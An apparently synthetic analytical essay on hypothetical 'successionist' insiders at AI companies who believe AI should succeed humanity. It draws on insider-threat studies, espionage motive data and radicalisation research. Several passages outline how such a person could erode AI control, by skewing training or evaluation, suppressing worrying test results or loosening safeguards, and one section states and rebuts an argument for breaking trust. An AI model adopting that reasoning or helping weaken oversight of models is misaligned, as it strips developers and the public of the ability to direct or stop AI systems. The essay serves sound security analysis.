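# Ideologically Motivated Insiders Who Might Push AI Development Toward Machine Autonomy

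## Insiders, and the belief that AI should succeed humanity

In personnel security, an insider is a person with legitimate access to an organisation who betrays its trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The succession view is the belief that artificial intelligence should, or may rightly, take over the future from humanity, and people who hold it are called successionists. A successionist insider is a hypothetical person at an AI company who holds this view and secretly uses a trusted position to advance machine autonomy, meaning an AI system's ability to pursue goals without people being able to direct, correct or stop it. Nobody has publicly documented such a case, but security practitioners have studied insiders for decades, and some people who build AI have said openly that they could accept, or would welcome, an AI successor.

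### Insider risk

The definition of an insider given above follows Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI. Paul Martin is a former head of the British government's protective security centre, and Sarah Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They say an organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, such as data, infrastructure or its reputation. An insider exploits that access, or intends to, in ways that could cause harm. Insider risk is the security risk from people trusted with access, and Martin and Mercer measure a security risk by the harm likely to follow if nobody takes further action.

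Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defines "insider" much more broadly. It formerly counted only people who exploited, or intended to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Since May 2023 it has counted anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes a loyal cleaner and a researcher who resigned last year. NPSA changed the definition partly to show its customers that people do damage by accident as well as on purpose. Its literature review also found that most definitions are based on access and don't require malice, and it thought its old wording failed to distinguish clearly between a whole workforce and the few dangerous people in it. It now reserves "insider threat" for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the American cybersecurity agency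 CISA, also covers harm that people do "intentionally or unintentionally".

The wide sense is suited to planning safeguards, because an employer cannot know who will turn out to be careless or hostile, while the narrow sense fits the hypothetical successionist, who would betray the employer deliberately.

Martin and Mercer sort known insiders by characteristics including whether they act deliberately, whether an outside party directs them, how well they conceal the act, when they became inclined to do it and how much access they have. A person secretly serving the succession view would be acting deliberately and without outside direction. Most known insiders formed hostile intentions after joining, but a successionist might either take a job at an AI company because of the belief or acquire the belief there.

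Criminal investigators traditionally ask whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity to commit a crime. NPSA's guidance on assessing the risk of particular roles similarly defines a threat as a hostile actor's intent and capability to take adverse action. Engineers at an AI company have means and opportunity by design, because the company hires them for their skill with models and then gives them models to work on. An engineer who would misuse the position may therefore differ from a colleague only in motive, which an employer cannot observe directly.

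### How a company builds a model, and who handles it

How much opportunity a job gives an insider depends on which stage of model development it involves. Companies divide the work differently, but the stages come in much the same order everywhere.

A large language model starts as a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers collect and filter an enormous amount of text and computer code. They then use thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Data teams choose the training data, and researchers choose the design and settings. Infrastructure staff keep the machines running, and some of them can access the systems that store the trained weights. Those systems are sensitive because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the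 model.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. Staff write example answers for the model to imitate. People or other models rate its outputs, and further training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of output more likely. Much of a model's character comes from this stage. Martin and Mercer observe that the finished systems reflect the values of their designers and fine-tuning staff as well as the opinions in the training data, and that many of the people who do the fine-tuning are poorly paid gig workers "whose ethical values are largely unknown". A researcher who decides what the ratings should reward can change a model much more than one rater among thousands, who presumably has very little effect.

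Evaluation overlaps with training and continues up to release. Company staff, and sometimes outside testers, give the model tasks to find out what it can do and whether it misbehaves, then write up the results for the managers who decide on release. Testers often work through an interface without access to the weights, and their influence comes from what they report to those managers.

At release, engineers load the model onto servers that customers can reach, add standing instructions that steer every conversation, and add filters against dangerous requests. Managers approve the launch, but engineers keep changing the product afterwards. In February 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, explained why its chatbot Grok had briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee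 who had changed Grok's instructions without approval. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't suggest that the employee believed AI should succeed humanity. If it is accurate, one person's edit reached the public before anyone with the authority to approve it had done so.

AI agents may be reducing the number of people who see a given change. An xAI engineer said on a podcast that "one person with like 20 agents" was rebuilding the company's core production interfaces, the channels through which other software reaches its models, according to IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job*. He meant this as praise for the agents, but it also means that one employee was overseeing work that would otherwise have had a team, each of whom could have noticed something odd.

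### Four positions on succession

Motive is harder to pin down than access, partly because people who talk about AI replacing humanity mean quite different things by it. Their positions form a ladder:

1. Expecting it. AI will take over from humanity, whether or not anyone likes the prospect.
2. Accepting it. If AI did take over, that could be all right.
3. Welcoming it. An AI successor would be a good thing, and people should aim to create one.
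4. Being willing to bring it about against the wishes of one's employer or of the public.

Of the four positions, only willingness to act against those wishes is an insider motive. Someone who holds any of the other three can work honestly at an AI company for an entire career.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man building AI at one of the big laboratories who expects AI to rule humanity but doesn't favor it. He told Teslo that once superintelligence arrives, he can see no future for humanity except under the rule of an AI, with luck a benevolent one. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. Someone resigned to this outcome has no reason to hasten it, and might well work to prevent it if he thought he could.

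Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher and Turing Award winner, has conditionally accepted the idea of AI succeeding humanity. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, by Landymore, relays remarks he made in an interview for a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price. Sutton said that if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to give way. He also compared AI to a child and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off, which is an objection to human control more than a wish for human extinction. The headline's claim that industry figures secretly hope for extinction goes well beyond either remark. Landymore adds that Sutton does not make the decisions at any big technology firm or design its models.

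People who accept the idea of AI succeeding humanity often do so only under certain conditions. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats AIs as more acceptable successors if they are clearly many distinct individuals, and also considers whether they would be conscious and have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Someone who holds such a view has reason to oppose a takeover by any AI that doesn't meet the conditions. An insider with this view might be among the first at a company to object to a careless release.

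Google cofounder Larry Page reportedly welcomes the idea that AI will succeed humanity. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution at a 2015 birthday party for Musk. The word "desirable" suggests approval, but another guest's memory of a party conversation is weak evidence of what Page thinks now.

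Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur and market researcher, argues explicitly that the purpose of developing advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humanity that people would want it to take their place. He has told audiences that it would be a mistake to tie moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes". He advocates this openly, speaking on stage under his own name to people who can respond, which is very different from acting covertly.

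Some statements are hard to classify. In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Torres (2026) records in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took Musk to be endorsing the replacement of humanity. The post can be read that way, but in the 2015 argument Musk disagreed with Page, who accused him of "speciesism" for it.

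Musk's position raises a question about the top step of the ladder. An employee who works towards an AI successor is an insider in the proper sense only if the employer would object. If the people who run the company want such a successor, the employee is following instructions and isn't betraying the employer. The company might still be acting against the wishes of the public, but that is a problem for regulators and voters, and personnel security can do little to help them with it.

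### Evidence from inside AI companies

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, gives the fullest account of successionists meeting together. In September 2025 she attended an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "worthy successor" idea. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, as were people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Samuel had agreed to name only the keynote speakers.

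Attending the symposium did not necessarily mean agreeing that AI should succeed humanity. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke there to say that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella, the organiser, congratulated him on his courage in coming. Faggella thought most of the room disagreed with Carson, but that is his impression of his own guests. Over drinks afterwards, Samuel found a mixture of views. Some guests were transhumanists, who want technology to remake human beings and so keep some version of humanity going. Others hoped for descendants who would leave humanity behind altogether.

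One conversation is stronger evidence than the guest list. A researcher from a major AI company, whom Samuel does not identify further, told her it was okay if humans did not survive at all, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. "On the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." So at least one person working at a leading company held, at least that evening, an extreme form of the accepting position. In Samuel's account, he did not mention doing anything to bring that outcome about.

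Michael Druggan left xAI in 2025. TechIssuesToday reports that the company dismissed him, and Druggan attributed this to his posts on X about his "stance on AI philosophy". In one exchange, another user wrote that they would prefer their child to live, and Druggan answered "Selfish tbh". Elsewhere he argued that if a future AI mattered morally 10^100 times as much as a human being, it would be "extremely selfish" of him to stand in its way, even if the AI endangered him and those dearest to him.

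After leaving, Druggan said that he was not "anti-human" and did not want extinction. He said that things other than humans can matter morally because of their intelligence and emotion, regardless of their DNA, and that creating superintelligence was "worth the risk". Taken at his word, he welcomes the successor and accepts the danger to humanity that comes with creating it. TechIssuesToday reports no misuse of access, and anyone who read his account could see his views. A colleague who shared them might conclude that it is safer to keep quiet, and employers would then know less than before about what their staff believe.

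People at AI companies have also spoken against this view. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", in a post covered in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He wants technology to give all humans greater agency.

No one knows how many people in the industry hold the succession view, and guesses differ. Samuel says that it "is not a fringe view". Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that "the number of people who hold that belief is small" but that they hold positions of great influence. Teslo, three weeks after moving to San Francisco, found that many people there regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, a milder view. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes the sharper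 charge that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, "might risk human extinction" to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs, but he doesn't say how many would.

TechIssuesToday reports that Reddit users were saying ten per cent of AI researchers think human extinction might be okay if AI is superior. The site calls the figure "supposed" and names no survey behind it, so it can't be used as a base rate, meaning the share of researchers who hold this view. A survey that could supply one would have to ask about each position on the ladder separately, because a researcher who expects succession and dreads it might otherwise give the same answer as one who longs for it.

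*The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives a plausible account of why some people who build AI might come to hold this view. They want to be on the right side of history but are working on something that might end badly. To resolve this tension, they may tell themselves that it is better for the good guys to build it first, that safety work requires being close to AI development, or that the risk is not so high. Some instead decide that humanity's replacement would be no tragedy, a response the essay calls "less common but unsurprising". If this account is right, working at an AI company may turn some employees into successionists, and checks at hiring would miss them. The essay does not measure how often this happens.

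Any count of successionists would also depend on how the term is defined. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres, a longstanding critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, argues that the label obscures a larger group there who reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to supersede the biological species. They want to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and who signed up with a company that proposes to digitise his brain. Some who favour posthumans say that ordinary people would live on alongside them. Torres finds this implausible, since posthumans would have no use for a species that competes with them for resources.

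That last step is Torres's prediction of where such views lead, and it does not show that their holders want humanity gone. Torres's distinction is still useful for thinking about insiders because it separates people by what they need from AI. By Torres's own account, those who hope to merge with AI or upload their minds want an "aligned" superintelligence, one that does what they intend, so they have a reason to keep it under control. But a biologist at Samuel's table who was eager for humans to merge with AI proposed to have AI work out how and then "take it off the leash". For machine autonomy, the important question is whether someone wants people to keep the ability to stop an AI, which is separate from whether they call themselves a successionist.

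None of the recorded statements by Sutton, Faggella, Druggan or the symposium guests whom Samuel quotes shows a willingness to deceive an employer, and neither does the remark attributed to Page. The lack of any documented covert act is weaker evidence than it seems that none has occurred, since Martin and Mercer warn that the best insiders may never be discovered and that organisations tend to mistake absence of evidence for evidence of absence. But it does not show that successionist insiders exist either, because an undetected case would look the same as one that never happened.

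## How acting from conviction differs from spying, theft and revenge

Nobody has documented a successionist insider, so the nearest evidence comes from people who betrayed an employer or a government for other reasons. Security agencies and academics have collected hundreds of such cases. Some were ideological insiders, who acted mainly from a conviction about what is right rather than for money, under pressure or out of grievance. They served foreign states or political and religious causes, so they are only an analogy for someone who wants to help a machine.

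### The MICE scheme and its limits

Intelligence officers have long sorted spies' motives under the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, coercion or compromise, and ego. According to *All About MICE*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the CIA drew these categories from its experience of what makes someone a manageable agent. A spy might need cash, believe in the other side's cause, fear exposure or want to feel important. *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) defines an ideology as a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be, and the succession view fits that definition.

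MICE is a list of what a case officer can offer or threaten in order to recruit an employee. ASIS International applies it to companies, where the recruiter is a competitor or a state-backed group. It is less suited to people who need no persuading because they thought of the plan themselves.

It also can't explain why spies are so rare. Irvin points out that if money or ideology were enough, everyone with access to secrets would be susceptible, and a recruiter would only have to find the right motive and apply enough of it. He prefers the theory of the psychiatrist David Charney, who thinks spies feel an intolerable sense of personal failure, which people around them may not notice, and use money or a cause to restore their self-esteem. Charney's evidence is thin. Herbig (2017) reports in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* that he interviewed three spies, all of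 whom had wanted money. *Psychology of Espionage*, an article on the CIA's website, similarly treats an acute personal crisis as essential, along with traits such as thrill seeking or a sense of entitlement. If these accounts are even roughly right, an employer who knew every employee's opinion of AI succession would still not know which of them to worry about.

Most cases also involve more than one motive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who became a millionaire by spying, started because he wanted $50,000 to pay off debts. Herbig quotes his later explanation that he did it for the money because of "what it said about me", which was that he was not a failure, so his motive could be classed as money or ego. Motives can also change. David Smith, a security guard at the British embassy in Berlin, became a spy after his wife moved back to Ukraine and he began drinking heavily. NPSA's *If you have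 people, you have an Insider Risk* concludes that money does not seem to have been his main motive, though it later became a secondary one.

### What the British and American cases show

Britain's main collection of cases is the Insider Data Collection Study, which the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), now NPSA, published in 2013. NPSA's *Monitoring and Assessment* reports the study's finding that some organisations had not regularly used their own technical or financial audits to look for irregularities. In others, one department knew about an employee's troubling behaviour and did not tell the rest. Some insiders could act only because of such failures, and others carried on for longer than they should have.

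In its pandemic guidance, CPNI (2021) also told employers to watch for four kinds of insider: people who join to do harm, staff whom a third party recruits or coerces, staff who act on their own initiative, and former employees. A successionist who acquired the belief at work would fit the third group, except that CPNI describes its members as acting "for their own benefit", and a successionist might expect no benefit, or might expect to die.

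The warning signs that British employers learn to look for also fit the successionist poorly. NPSA lists ideology as a possible motive alongside financial gain, revenge or notoriety, and fear or coercion. But the employee risk factors it lists are personal problems, physical or psychological problems, declining work and uncertain employment. These describe someone whose life or job is going badly, while a successionist might be happy, healthy and very good at the job.

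*Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* (Whitty, 2018) examines 99 insider attacks in Britain through interviews with people who had dealt with the insider, including investigators, line managers and coworkers. Whitty found several pathways to an attack. Besides the disgruntled employee, her types include the show-off, the career criminal and the addict. The interviews could reveal details of an insider's working life that never reached a newspaper or a court, but coworkers who know about the attack may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were.

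Herbig's study for PERSEREC, a US Department of Defense research centre, gives the best figures on motive. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences from 1947 onwards. Coders took the details from published sources and grouped people by the year they began offending. The table shows the percentage of each group for whom each motive was the only or main one, and the last row shows the percentage with more than one motive.

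| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44 | 63 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 22 | 18 | 35 |
| Disgruntlement | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| Ingratiation | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Coercion | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| More than one motive | 35 | 54 | 67 |

Money was the most common main motive in every period, but since 1990 divided loyalties have been almost as common. In the latest group, nine of the people with a single motive acted from divided loyalties and seven for money. Coercion, the C in MICE, has not been anyone's main motive since 1980.

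The rise in divided loyalties does not show a rise in ideology, because Herbig uses the term for any commitment to another country or cause that a person puts before the United States. It covers both a convinced communist and someone who wants to help the country where they grew up. She suggests that travel and the internet have made foreign ties easier to keep up, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. The latest figures also include more kinds of offence. Classic espionage, which means passing national security secrets to a foreign government, fell from 94 per cent of the earliest group to 78 per cent of the latest. The rest were leaks, export violations and similar offences.

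The coders had to judge motives from written accounts, without interviewing anyone, and Herbig calls those judgements subjective. For some offenders, the only evidence was what they said after their arrest, when spies tend to view their past intentions generously.

CPNI and Herbig could count only people who were caught. For Herbig's latest group, published accounts mention 107 methods of detection, including 38 of surveillance, 24 tips, ten telephone taps and eight offers to sell secrets. Many of these methods work best on people who deal with someone else, such as a buyer, a foreign official or an accomplice, so a person who deals with nobody is harder to catch in these ways and less likely to appear in the data. Herbig also studied only espionage-related offences, which nearly always involve passing information to someone who shouldn't have it. An engineer who secretly made a model harder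 to control, but passed nothing to anyone, would not have been in her study even after confessing.

### Four kinds of insider compared

The table below compares a successionist with three familiar kinds of insider: one who steals for money, one who spies for a foreign state and one who wants revenge. These types are simplified, and real people often combine them. The entries in the successionist column are inferences.

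| | Paid thief | Recruited spy | Aggrieved employee | Successionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The thief and any buyer | A foreign state, and often the spy | Nobody, apart from the employee's satisfaction | An AI that may not exist yet |
| Outside handler | Sometimes a buyer | Yes | Usually none | None needed |
| Does money or data move? | Yes | Data does, and money often does | Often neither | Perhaps neither |
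| What counts as success | Getting paid and not getting caught | A continuing supply of secrets | Harm or embarrassment to the employer | AI that people are less able to direct or stop |
| How far punishment deters | Considerably, if the thief thinks about it | Less if the spy is a believer | Little, while the anger lasts | Perhaps little, though early discovery would defeat the plan |
| Trace left | Transactions and unexplained money | Contacts, meetings and copied documents | Complaints, quarrels and visible damage | Decisions at work that may look like enthusiasm |

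American research on banks and finance firms supports much of the table's column on thieves. CU Times' *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (2004) reports that most of the insiders studied wanted financial gain. Insiders had planned 81 per cent of the incidents in advance, and in 85 per cent of cases a coworker, friend or relative knew something about it. Many insiders had not considered the consequences for themselves, so the researchers recommended that employers make the risk of prosecution better known.

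An aggrieved employee often does damage that everyone can see. BaMaung, McIlhatton and colleagues (2016), in *The Enemy Within?*, describe a telecommunications worker who, after being told to resign, sabotaged the company's computers and cut off emergency calls in four major cities. They also cite a study in which nearly all the insiders had shown signs of disgruntlement and personal problems between one month and four years before they attacked. Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* likewise says that such signs preceded many incidents, giving companies a chance to prevent them or limit the damage. But BaMaung and colleagues also report that the vast majority of disgruntled staff never attack, so the signs are a poor guide to who will.

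Like many spies, a successionist would work unpaid. In Herbig's latest group, 68 per cent of those whose payment she could establish received nothing. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid had been stopped before they could hand anything over, but about a quarter had acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not ask for money. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades out of commitment to its revolution and took no money. Their bank records would have shown no payments from Havana, and they lasted longer than most paid spies.

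The Myerses, however, reported to Cuba. Another unpaid case in Herbig's study shows how closely a state can direct a willing helper. Ben-Ami Kadish was an engineer at a US Army arsenal who had grown up in British Palestine and fought for Israeli independence. Between 1979 and 1985 he shared about 150 classified documents with a science adviser at the Israeli consulate in New York, who telephoned him to request documents by title. An investigator could in principle have found evidence of these calls and visits, but a successionist working alone would have no such contact with a handler.

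Thieves and spies have to get something out of the building, and many security controls are designed to detect that. The same controls would apply to a successionist who wanted to copy a model's weights, and the file would be very large. But someone who wants AI to escape human direction may not need to take anything. A person who helps decide how a model is trained, or how thoroughly it is tested, could affect its later behaviour without moving any file they weren't supposed to move.

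A successionist may be acting on behalf of an AI that does not exist yet. Cuba could tell the Myerses what it needed and whether their last delivery had been useful, but a future AI can't give that guidance. The successionist has to predict which actions today will lead to the right kind of successor, and could easily be wrong. Someone who wants a conscious, curious successor might weaken the safeguards on a model that turns out to be neither. This uncertainty gives a thoughtful successionist a reason not to act in secret. It would carry less weight with an employee who decided that an existing model already deserved their loyalty, because that model could answer questions and make requests.

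Stolen money is not much use to a thief in prison, but prison doesn't threaten a successionist's reward in the same way, since the AI would carry on without them. A person who believes that the future of intelligence in the universe is at stake may also think several years in prison are worth it. Herbig's figures suggest that fear of prison has limits even for people who want money. She calls spying by Americans "a loser's game", yet people still did it even though it paid poorly and usually ended in prison.

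A successionist has no reason to make a change, however strong their belief, if they expect colleagues to find and undo it before it has any effect. Deterring this kind of insider therefore depends more on how likely the company is to catch the change in time than on how severe the penalty is.

Unlike a thief who sells customer records or a spy who secretly meets a foreign intelligence officer, a successionist at an AI company may do nothing that an honest employee wouldn't also do. Many honest employees want to release a model sooner, give it more independence or drop a test they think is a waste of time. They may be right, and their managers may agree. A successionist could argue for the same decisions in the same meetings. The conduct itself would be clearly wrong only if the person lied about a result or went around an approval.

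Managers can misread even very open signs. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. BaMaung and colleagues write that he had defended Osama bin Laden in papers and that colleagues had thought of him as a ticking time bomb, yet his managers took his views for a keen interest in Islamic culture, and the Army promoted him. No known successionist has done anything like Hasan's mass shooting, and the comparison concerns only his managers' acceptance of an innocent explanation. A manager at an AI company who heard a colleague look forward to machine successors would also have an innocent explanation, and it would nearly always be correct.

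### Where the types overlap

A successionist could work with others or for pay, although the comparison assumes neither. A foreign intelligence service could recruit a successionist by appealing to their beliefs. *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment* (2026), the annual assessment by the country's security service (NZSIS), says that foreign states are increasingly targeting insiders for espionage. An employee of an AI company who thinks it is wrong for one company to keep a powerful model to itself might listen to a stranger who agrees.

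A government that steals a model presumably wants to control it, while a successionist wants nobody to, so its recruiter would probably have to lie about who was asking. Intelligence officers call this a false flag. In one case that Herbig describes, Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, gave secret information to Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who said it was going to Taiwan but was really working for China. Bergersen's main motive was money, along with free trips to Las Vegas and the promise of a job, so his case does not show that the trick works on believers. It does show that an insider can be badly mistaken about whom they are helping.

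Martin and Mercer say that the insiders with the greatest potential for harm are those whom a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs. Such recruitment would make a successionist more dangerous, but it would also create contacts that investigators could discover, which a lone successionist doesn't have. Rajib Karim, an IT worker at British Airways who acted from conviction, shared information with the al-Qaeda cleric Anwar al-Awlaki and was plotting to blow up an aircraft. BaMaung and colleagues report that he was arrested in 2010 after that contact was discovered. He might have been much harder to find if he had told no one.

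An insider can have a financial motive without being paid by a recruiter. AI companies commonly give staff shares or stock options, which become more valuable if the company grows quickly. An engineer who holds them gains from fast progress and early releases, which a successionist may want for other reasons. No study of insiders seems to have looked at this combination. If the engineer cut corners to bring a launch forward, an investigator would find no suspicious payments, because the only payment was legal and came from the employer. The investigator also couldn't tell from the launch alone whether the engineer acted out of successionist belief, for the shares, or because the model seemed ready.

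Employees who own shares also have something to lose. A scandal or a serious accident could wipe out the shares' value, so an employee who cared mostly about money would have good reason to avoid anything that might ruin the company. If someone took a step that served an AI successor and was likely to cost them a fortune, that would be much better evidence of conviction than rushing development in a way that made them rich.

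Ego is even harder to separate from belief. In Herbig's broader count, which includes minor motives, recognition or ego made up 2 per cent of all motives in the earliest group and 13 per cent in the latest. Someone who believes they are helping to bring about the next stage of intelligence also believes they have a very important role in history, and may enjoy that more than they realise. Asking them might not settle the matter because, as Martin and Mercer note, people can explain their decisions honestly and still be wrong about their motives.

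## When the belief leads to action

Most people who hold an extreme opinion never act on it. Much of the evidence for this comes from psychologists who study terrorism. It is only an analogy for AI companies, because a successionist insider would not need to use violence, but it concerns the same gap between believing that a drastic act would be right and carrying it out.

### Radical opinions and radical actions

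*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes radicalisation using two separate pyramids, one for what people think and one for what they do. Each narrows towards the top because fewer people reach the higher levels. This differs from the model that researchers and security officials often used after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which a person's beliefs harden along a single path until violence follows.

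| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal moral duty to use violence | Attacks civilians |
| Third | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Second | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Campaigns legally |
| Base | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can skip levels, and someone high in one pyramid is not necessarily high in the other. In this model, all four positions on AI succession, from expecting it to being willing to force it on others, are opinions. Willingness to deceive an employer is also only an opinion until the person acts on it.

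McCauley and Moskalenko say that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. Their evidence comes partly from polls, in which at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. From this they estimate that about 50,000 adults in each country hold that view, and they put the number who took jihadist action at perhaps hundreds. Five hundred would be one per cent. This comparison relies on two rough estimates, and nobody followed the 50,000 to see what they did. It would be even less reliable for insiders, because a quiet betrayal at work is easier to miss than a bombing.

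The share of people who hold a grievance can also change much more than the share who justify violence over it. McCauley (2020), in *The ABC Model*, reports internet polls of American Muslims in which the share who saw the war on terrorism as a war on Islam fell from 47 to 30 per cent between January and June 2016, while the share who justified violence against civilians fell only from 10 to 8 per cent. In separate research on people's intentions, McCauley and Moskalenko found that willingness to campaign legally and willingness to break the law were distinct dimensions. By analogy, giving speeches in favour of an AI successor does not mean that someone is close to committing sabotage.

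Action can also come before belief. People join militant groups out of love for a friend who belongs, for status, to escape their problems, or through small steps that each make the next one easier. Some adopt the ideology only afterwards. Similarly, an engineer who cut corners on safety for ordinary reasons might later adopt the succession view because it makes the corner-cutting look respectable.

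### Why a few people cross over

Beliefs still matter. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), a review of 127 studies, also puts the share of radicals who turn violent below one per cent, but reports that radical attitudes correlate strongly with radical behaviour. Both can be true. Suppose that one in 100,000 people without a radical belief commits a violent act, and one in 200 people with it. Believers are then 500 times as likely to commit a violent act, even though 99.5 per cent of them never do.

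Wolfowicz and colleagues also point out that the two pyramids sort people into levels without explaining why one person moves from opinion to action and a similar person doesn't. They add that a question about someone's attitude must be specific to a behaviour to predict it. Whether a researcher thinks AI should one day inherit the future is a very general question, so the answer would be a poor guide to whether that researcher would lie about a test result next month.

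James Khalil, John Horgan and Martine Zeuthen propose a rival model that plots a person's attitudes and behaviour on one graph. They argue that political grievances drive radical opinions, while personal incentives such as pay, status, adventure and revenge drive action. McCauley objects that some people act without any such reward. Clayton Waagner twice shut down American abortion clinics by sending them letters containing fake anthrax, and left his wife and children because he felt he had to save infants. McCauley and Moskalenko call people like Waagner "caring-compelled" and describe them as normal, sociable and even idealistic, with unusually strong sympathy for those they see as victims. A successionist who saw AI minds as victims might have a similar motive.

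The largest recent survey asked 10,407 people in 40 countries how willing they would be to use violence for their party or religion. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, tested 12 known risk factors against one another, and three kept a clear link with willingness:

- moral neutralisation, which means justifying violence to oneself
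- obsessive passion, in which the cause controls the person
- a sense that one's group suffers discrimination

Moral neutralisation and obsessive passion also showed the link among 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. The researchers measured what people said they would do, at a single point in time, so the results cannot show that any of these factors makes people act. A successionist could have some version of each factor: an argument that excuses deceit, a consuming commitment, and a belief that people treat machines unjustly.

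Circumstances matter as well as psychology. *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) compared 103 extremists who became involved in terrorist violence with 103 who did not. The most important risk factors were belonging to a movement with an exclusively violent strategy and having access to weapons. Leiden University researchers studying the same subject found that strong social ties, such as those formed through work, tend to hold people back, and that many extremist groups avoid violence because they know the state would crush them. A successionist working alone would have no group to impose that restraint.

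A job at an AI company provides access as well as those social ties. Humam al-Balawi, who killed several CIA officers in Afghanistan, had praised jihad online for months without acting on it. Then Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan to make contact with al-Qaeda's leaders, and militants there gave him a bomb. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few radicals act.

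There is reason to be careful with the 99 per cent figure. Most people who favour AI succession have no access to an advanced model, so their inaction is weak evidence of what they would do with it. An insider's act could also be much smaller than a bombing, and a person who would never hurt anyone might still keep quiet about a worrying result. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, add that what people believe others think can encourage or discourage political violence. An engineer whose friends all talk calmly about AI replacing humanity may expect them to approve of such an act.

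### The argument for breaking trust

A successionist who acted covertly would probably want to believe that it was right. The following argument could persuade them, although none of the successionists quoted earlier has argued for its conclusion:

1. Future AI minds could matter far more than people do.
2. Delay or human control would prevent those minds from existing, or would harm them.
3. One person in the right job can change the outcome.
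4. Therefore that person is justified in breaking an employer's trust.

The argument depends heavily on how much the future minds matter. The expected benefit of acting is the chance that one person's act makes the difference, multiplied by the chance that the resulting minds have moral standing, multiplied by their value. Druggan's hypothetical AI matters 10^100 times as much as a human being. Even if each chance were only one in a trillion, the expected benefit would equal 10^76 human lives. On this reasoning, anyone who names a large enough number can justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and many think it shows a fault in the method of calculation.

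Even a successionist who accepts the enormous number has a problem, because the number makes any mistake enormous too. Nobody knows whether any existing AI system is conscious, or what would give a machine moral standing. A chatbot's claim to have feelings is weak evidence, because the chatbot learned to write from people who have feelings, and its developer can train it to claim or deny having them. Someone who thinks intelligence is enough for moral standing, even without consciousness, would have to explain why a brilliant machine that feels nothing should matter more than a child.

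A successor built in a rush could also be worthless. It might have no experiences at all, or spend the next billion years on some trivial goal. If people can hand over the future only once, the successionist would have lost the valuable future they wanted.

Someone who cares about the very long term should worry far more about creating a worthless successor than about delay. If a good successor would last a billion years and every year were equally valuable, waiting ten years would lose one part in 100 million of the total value. If ten years of research lowered the chance of a worthless successor by one percentage point, the gain would be a million times as large as the loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in 2003 and concluded that people who want a vast future should put safety ahead of speed.

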